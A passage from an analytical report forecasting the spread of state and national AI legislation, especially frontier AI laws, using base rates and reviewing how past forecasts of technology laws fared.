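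The last adjustment, another 15 per cent, is for designs that stall or that states repeal. Three states, including Utah, adopted Utah's digital signature design before it lost favour, so three adopters do not guarantee a fourth. Repeal of an individual law matters less. Two of the 33 election deepfake laws are no longer in effect, so a forecast of frontier laws in force at the end of 2029 should be at most one state lower than a forecast of enactments.

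| Course of events | Chance | Rate used | New states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread stops after the 2027 sessions | 30% | 5% for one year | 2 | 5 |
| Gradual spread | 50% | 5% for three years | 7 | 10 |
| Burst from 2028 | 20% | 5% for one year, then 23% for two | 21 | 24 |

The weighted average is about eight new states, for a total of 11. The small chance of a burst pulls that average up, so the most useful single forecast is about nine states in total. Allowing for chance within each row, the total has roughly a four-in-five chance of falling between 4 and 24. Frontier laws have a little less than an even chance of reaching ten states by the end of 2029, and less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 25.

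The percentages in the second column are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others. Moving ten percentage points from gradual spread to a burst raises the average by 1.4 states. The width of the range matters more than its centre, so a company planning for 2030 should be ready for either five state laws or twenty.

### Objections to the method

Forecasts of this kind are biased towards success. The general rate of 5 per cent comes only from policies that reached at least five states, and frontier laws have reached three. In technology law, Utah's digital signature design, the uniform act on software licences, opt-in rules for spam and Colorado's first AI act all fell well short of ten states, while seven of the nine kinds of law in the comparison table reached ten. Together, the two groups suggest a failure rate of at least a third. The true rate must be higher, since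 these four failures were noticed only because states did legislate on the same subjects. The chance of stalling should therefore be estimated separately from the speed, as in the scenarios above. Their 15 per cent is lower than a third because it covers only three years and because the frontier design has already been through one round of imitation, with its costs reduced.

Anyone can also choose a reference class to suit a conclusion. A lobbyist who wants Congress to pre-empt state law can cite breach notification and warn of 26 different frontier laws by 2029, while an opponent can cite the general rate and predict only ten. The term "AI legislation" can also be defined selectively. Goodwin's *Congress State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 state AI bills in 2026, but only one state passed a frontier law that year. No choice is neutral, but a forecaster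 can make selective choices easier to spot by publishing the results for every plausible class and by naming the features that justify a preference before seeing those results. Frontier laws resemble privacy laws in having a ready text and no trigger, and they resemble breach notification laws in having a modest cost. That combination supports a rate near 5 or 6.5 per cent now and a much higher one if a trigger occurs.

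A third objection is that old rates must be too low for AI because it changes much faster than email or databases did. The pace of a technology matters mainly through the events it produces. Spam laws, for example, spread faster as spam got worse. But legislatures still meet on the same calendar, and companies still lobby them. In the first half of 2026, 14 states passed companion chatbot laws, one passed a frontier law and none copied Colorado's AI act. All three kinds of law concern AI, so the technology's pace alone cannot explain why they spread at different speeds. Rapid change can also shorten a law's life. Colorado replaced its AI act in two years, while Utah took eleven to abandon its digital signature law.

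The formula also treats each state's decision as independent, but states watch one another, as Kohler's account of the shared Connecticut draft and Illinois's use of California's law show. This affects the range more than the central estimate. If the average rate is right, the expected number of new states is the same whether they act separately or together, but copying makes results far from the average more likely. If 47 states each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a law each year, the number of new laws over three years would fall between 4 and 10 about four times in five. The scenarios imply a range of 1 to 21 new states, which is several times as wide, mostly because it allows for states stopping together or moving together.

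### Forecasts for countries

State rates should not be applied to countries. By Greenleaf's counts, data protection laws spread at about 1 per cent a year or less for their first two decades and did not exceed 5 per cent a year until the fifth. General AI statutes have so far spread at about 1.1 per cent a year outside the EU. If the remaining 182 countries and territories adopt them at that rate, about six more will have one by the end of 2029. At the rate data protection laws reached in the 2010s, 30 more would.

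The lower number is the better guide, but it is rough. The five enactments since the EU signed its AI Act are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with 2 to 14 more over three years. If statutes that draw substantially on the EU's keep passing at their current rate, there will be about three more of them.

Constangy likewise attributes the lack of imitation so far to the priority most other governments give innovation. The lag could be shorter than among the American states, because most national parliaments sit for much of the year and a government with a secure majority can pass a bill whenever it chooses. But without a common deadline or a shared news event, countries have less reason to act at the same time, so there will probably be fewer bursts like that of 2005.

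Rules for frontier AI may spread between countries without new statutes. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and companies' voluntary commitments in Seoul. Under all nine, developers would write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. Because developers can reuse the same documents, a national frontier law would add little to their work, but it would also be less urgent.

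## Forecasts of technology law that failed or held

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view studies the details of the case, such as who supports a bill and what remains to be negotiated, and imagines how events will unfold. The outside view is based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman learned the difference while writing a school textbook with colleagues. They expected to finish in about two years, although one of them knew that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. Reference-class forecasting applies the outside view by choosing comparable cases, finding out how they ended, and adjusting only for features that clearly set the new case apart.

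Past forecasts of technology law can test this method if the base rate uses only information available at the time. A simple base rate for federal laws is the number of general laws Congress passed, divided by the number of years, summed across subjects, in which some state had a law and Congress had no general one. By March 2005 those years totalled about 14: 5.3 for electronic signatures, 6.4 for spam and 2.5 for breach notification. Congress had passed two laws, E-SIGN and CAN-SPAM, which gives a rate of 14 per cent a year. Adding later years and subjects lowers the rate to 8 per cent by January 2015 and 4 per cent by January 2025. These rates are higher than the 2 per cent a year for pre-emption because they include federal laws that left most state laws in place.

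### A federal breach law, 2005 and 2015

On 21 March 2005, weeks after the ChoicePoint scandal broke, *Congress Arms for Data Protection Legislation* (Carlson, 2005) reported the "almost-certain passage" of a data protection law "by this Congress". A duty to notify victims seemed the most likely measure to pass. Evidence specific to the case supported the forecast, as data brokers accepted such a duty and the head of the Federal Trade Commission favoured a national law. The base rate, however, gave a 24 per cent chance, and that Congress ended in January 2007 without passing a data protection law.

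By November 2005, supporters who had expected a quick law were looking to 2006. Nextgov's *Debate continues on data privacy bill* (2005) reported that at least half a dozen committees were working on data privacy and that members disagreed about whether a federal law should displace state laws. Paul Kurtz, who ran a security industry group, saw "a decent chance of having something happen in 2006"; the base rate was 14 per cent. Other experts were already predicting what the final bill would contain, starting with pre-emption of state laws.

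A more sceptical forecast from the same month proved correct. Singel (2005) reported that people who followed Congress doubted it would pass a data security bill by the end of the year. A consumer lawyer told him that companies were already behaving as if a national notification law existed, which made a real one less urgent.

In January 2015 Representative Marsha Blackburn told a retail conference that a federal data breach notification law would happen "within the next year", according to Forbes' *Data Breach Notification Legislation Getting Ready For Prime Time* (2015). Her colleague Peter Welch, who led a House working group on privacy with her, agreed. Their role meant they knew the negotiations well. But the law firm Mintz counted 33 earlier proposals in Congress, and none had become a general notification law. The base rate was 8 per cent, and Congress still has not passed such a law.

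### A federal privacy law in 2019 or 2020

Hayes cites a Reuters report of 27 November 2018 in which a senator said a draft privacy bill could come early the next year. A month later, Bloomberg Law wrote in its *2019 Outlook* (2018) that it expected Congress to begin "an ambitious effort" to pass one. In February 2019, Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said "it would be nice to have it on the president's desk this year" (Roll Call, *Senate Commerce chairman eyes data privacy bill this year* (2019)). His predecessor, Thune, wrote in *Congress Must Act to Strengthen Consumer Data Privacy* (2019) that he was confident Congress could be ready to consider a bill that year.

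These four statements referred to a draft, an effort, a hope and a possible debate, and none predicted a law. Yet by the spring there was "widespread sentiment" that Congress would finally pass a privacy law in 2019, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Privacy Legislation* (2019), although the base rate was 7 per cent. Even the drafts were late, since the committee's leading Republican and Democrat produced rival versions only in late November. Roll Call's *Data privacy bill faces long odds as states, EU move ahead* (2019) had been more accurate in March.

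Cameron Kerry, a privacy scholar at the Brookings Institution, gave an unusually full account of the inside view in *Game on* (2019). He sorted the issues by difficulty and found that the two drafts largely agreed on many of them, including people's rights to see and delete their data. The drafts were furthest apart on pre-emption and private lawsuits, which he called the "endgame issues". He still hoped for a law in 2020, although a fellow panellist had called him "ridiculously optimistic". Progress on the easier issues did little to make a law more likely while neither party would give way on the endgame issues.

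His optimism was common. In February 2020, 70 per cent of the 120 legal professionals polled by the legal services company Consilio thought a federal privacy law was very or somewhat likely that year (Schwab, 2020, *Legal Professionals Expect U.S. Will Pass Federal Privacy Regulations in 2020*). The base rate was about 6 per cent, which most people would call very unlikely, but only 6 per cent of respondents chose "very unlikely". The pandemic soon disrupted Congress's plans, but it cannot explain why Congress failed to pass a law in the following six years.

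The Brier score gives one way to compare such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecasters gave no numbers, so the probabilities in the second column are rough estimates from their wording.

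| Forecast | Probability implied | Base rate | Forecast's score | Base rate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson: breach law by January 2007 | 95% | 24% | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Kurtz: breach law in 2006 | 50% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Blackburn: breach law by January 2016 | 90% | 8% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Typical respondent to Consilio: privacy law in 2020 | 60% | 6% | 0.36 | Under 0.01 |

The table makes the base rate look better than it should, because Congress failed to act in all four cases. Anyone who always predicted failure would have had a perfect score of 0.

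### Copies of Colorado's AI act

On 9 May 2024, before Governor Polis had signed Colorado's AI act, the lobbying firm BGR Group predicted that other states would probably soon copy all or part of the bill (*Colorado SB 205*, 2024). The law firm Taft, in *Colorado Passes Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulatory Bill*, also expected other states to follow, and the reporter Grande (2024), in *Colo. AI Bias Law Lays 'Foundation' For New State Patchwork*, thought the law was likely to inspire them.

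These predictions seemed to be coming true in early 2025. MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reported that legislators planned to introduce similar bills in "at least a dozen or two states". In February, Ball's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025) listed twelve states considering such bills. He warned that, without a major change of course, AI would "within a year or two" become the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history. In March, Law360's *Looming Virginia AI Bill Likely Just Start Of State Law Flood* (2025) quoted a lawyer who thought a veto in Virginia "likely wouldn't dissuade other states". Governor Youngkin vetoed the bill ten days later. None of the twelve states on Ball's list has enacted a Colorado-style act.

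The general base rate would have given a wrong forecast here too. At 5 per cent a year, about five of the other 49 states would have copied Colorado by the end of 2026, and the chance that none would was under 1 per cent. The records of breach notification and privacy laws were better guides, since neither had spread to a second state after two full years. Polis's public doubts about the act were another reason to expect slow spread.

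Ball's predictions about bills were more accurate. In *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* (January 2025), he expected many more broad AI bills, including several on frontier developers, and both predictions held. He also noted that only a small fraction of the hundreds of AI bills from 2024 had passed.

### Three-quarters of the world's people

The research firm Gartner (2020) predicted that "modern privacy regulations" would cover 65 per cent of the world's population by 2023, up from 10 per cent in 2020. In May 2022, Gartner (2022) raised the forecast to 75 per cent by the end of 2024. Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer later reported that national privacy laws covered 6.3 billion people, or 79.3 per cent of the world's population, and concluded that coverage had exceeded Gartner's forecast.

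The forecast held by that measure, but Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer counted any national privacy law. They found that 120 countries already had one in 2017, so Gartner must have used a much stricter definition to arrive at its figure of 10 per cent for 2020.

The result also depended heavily on India, which has about 1.4 billion people. Without them, coverage falls from 79 to about 62 per cent. India enacted its law in 2023 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Gartner was therefore right if a law "covers" people once it is enacted, but probably wrong if it must be in force.

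The base rate across countries would have made the forecast look doubtful. In the early 2020s, about 10 per cent of countries without a data protection law passed one each year. At that rate, India had about a one in four chance of passing one between May 2022 and the end of 2024. When a forecast is about people rather than countries, the progress of bills in the largest countries matters more than the average rate.

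### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts that expected legislation to move more slowly than it did are harder to find, perhaps because predictions that nothing will happen rarely make news. Kerry, who had been too optimistic in 2019, made a small error in the other direction in March 2024, when he wrote in *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?* (Kerry, 2024) that no comprehensive bill was in sight. The American Privacy Rights Act appeared soon afterwards, though he was right to doubt that a law would pass.

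The 2025 pause in state privacy laws could have led to the same kind of error. Francis and Stauss asked whether it was "a turning tide", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. Privacy and AI* (2025) asked whether it was "a portent of stability". Both left the question open. Anyone who had answered yes would have predicted too slow a spread, because four states enacted privacy laws in 2026. The general rate of 5 per cent would have predicted one or two.

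### Forecasting platforms

Some websites publish probabilities estimated by crowds, which avoids having to interpret phrases such as "decent chance". In Metaculus' *Will the Senate Commerce committee reach an agreement on preemption*, a crowd of 43 forecasters gave a 1 per cent probability that the committee would agree in 2022 on how a federal privacy law should treat state laws, and the committee did not. The crowd on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* also gave a 1 per cent probability that a federal statute regulating AI would be enacted before 2026, and none was.

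These scores are nearly perfect, but they are weak evidence of foresight. RAND's figure is the last one before the question closed, when Congress had hardly any time left to act. It also depended on a definition under which the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes, which became law in May 2025, counted as a rule about content, not about AI systems. Under a looser definition that included the Act, the same 1 per cent forecast would have been badly wrong.

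The Manifold market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, about a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, resolved no. One trader thought others were overlooking the Senate's budget rules, which keep most unrelated provisions out of budget bills. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium to fit those rules, but the Senate removed it from the bill.

Traders gave pre-emption a better chance over a longer period. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 per cent in November 2025 and 24 per cent the following March. A figure above the base rate was reasonable, because the question counts even partial pre-emption and the White House was pushing for it. With a month left, no such bill is close to passing. Another open Manifold question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, stood at 26 per cent in May 2026.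 It could still resolve as yes without Congress acting, because an executive order would count.

### Where the forecasters went wrong

Many of the failed forecasts treated bills as if they were nearly laws. At least 32 states introduced breach notification bills in the first half of 2015, and most failed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *2015 Data Breach Legislation Six Month Review* (2015). Ten years later, MultiState was tracking 1,090 state bills on AI, according to its *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law* (2025), but that count is of little help in predicting how many would pass.

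Readers can make the same mistake with conditional statements. Bloomberg Government's *States Target AI-Enabled Discrimination in 2025 Legislative Push* (2025) noted that nearly a third of Americans would gain protection from biased AI if California, Connecticut, New York and Texas all passed pending bills. That was true, but if each bill had an independent one in four chance of passing, the chance of all four passing was 1 in 256.

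Forecasters also expected Congress to act as quickly as the states. Carlson was right that the ChoicePoint scandal would produce notification laws, but 22 states passed them in 2005 and Congress did not. Unlike a state bill, a federal bill usually has to settle whether it overrides state laws. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that differences between state laws are not usually enough to bring about pre-emption, and that the best opportunity for it comes after conflicting laws begin to multiply and before they become entrenched. For breach notification, that period was short because so many states passed laws in 2005.

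A recent burst of legislation can mislead forecasters as much as a recent pause. States had enacted seven new privacy laws in each of the previous two years when IAPP's *U.S. privacy outlook for 2025* (2025) described "many others in the pipeline" in January 2025. No state enacted one that year. The lawyers who expected a flood of AI acts were extrapolating from the same burst of privacy laws, and one told Law360 that history was likely to "repeat itself".

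Vetoes and delays upset forecasts even after legislatures had passed bills. When Law360 described Virginia as "on the brink" of regulating AI, the governor still had ten days to decide. The same article quoted a lawyer who advised companies to generally follow the strictest standard, which she said was Colorado's. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that Colorado's 2024 act will never take effect, so a company that took her advice may have prepared for duties it never had. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, also seen in the EU's decision to delay its AI Act. Forecasts of a law's effects therefore need a separate estimate of whether and when it will take effect.

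Other errors came from counting laws without checking what they contained. Gartner's forecast and the figure that seemed to confirm it used different definitions of a privacy law. BGR Group's prediction that states would copy "at least parts of" Colorado's bill could hardly fail, since almost any later AI law shares some part with it. A forecast is testable only if it names the provisions a law must contain to count.

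### When the base rate would have misled

The general base rate would have failed worst on deepfakes. At the end of 2023, five states had an election deepfake law and about ten had a sexual deepfake law. At the base rate of 5 per cent a year, those totals would have reached about 11 and 16 by the end of 2026. The actual totals are 33 and 48. The average rate did not predict a burst, although better image generators were already available and the number of bills had risen sharply in 2023. This was one of the few cases in which giving more weight to bills would have improved the forecast.

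Base rates also make federal successes look unlikely. In January 2003 the federal base rate gave a 9 per cent chance that Congress would pass a spam law that year, and in January 2025 it gave 4 per cent for a federal law on sexual deepfakes. Both passed, which gives the base rate Brier scores of 0.83 and 0.92, as bad as the worst forecasts in the table above. A sensible forecaster would have raised the probability as the bills advanced. The Senate's 97–0 vote on spam in October 2003 was strong evidence that the bill would pass. A committee vote is weaker evidence. The House privacy bill of 2022 cleared committee, but according to Kerry, Speaker Nancy Pelosi declined to bring it to the floor after objections from California's leaders.

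A single close precedent can mislead more than an average. Congress passed its spam law 6.4 years after the first state did. Applying that interval to breach notification would have predicted a federal law in early 2009. The spam case also suggested that a strict California law with a fixed starting date could force Congress to act. In September 2019, Davis Wright Tremaine thought that California's privacy law, due to take effect in January 2020, might still push Congress to act. But Congress had a well-advanced bill before California's spam ban was due to start, while in late 2019 it had only two rival privacy drafts. The firm had also recognized that the deadline might not work, because companies could decide that California's law was easier to live with than anything Congress would agree to.
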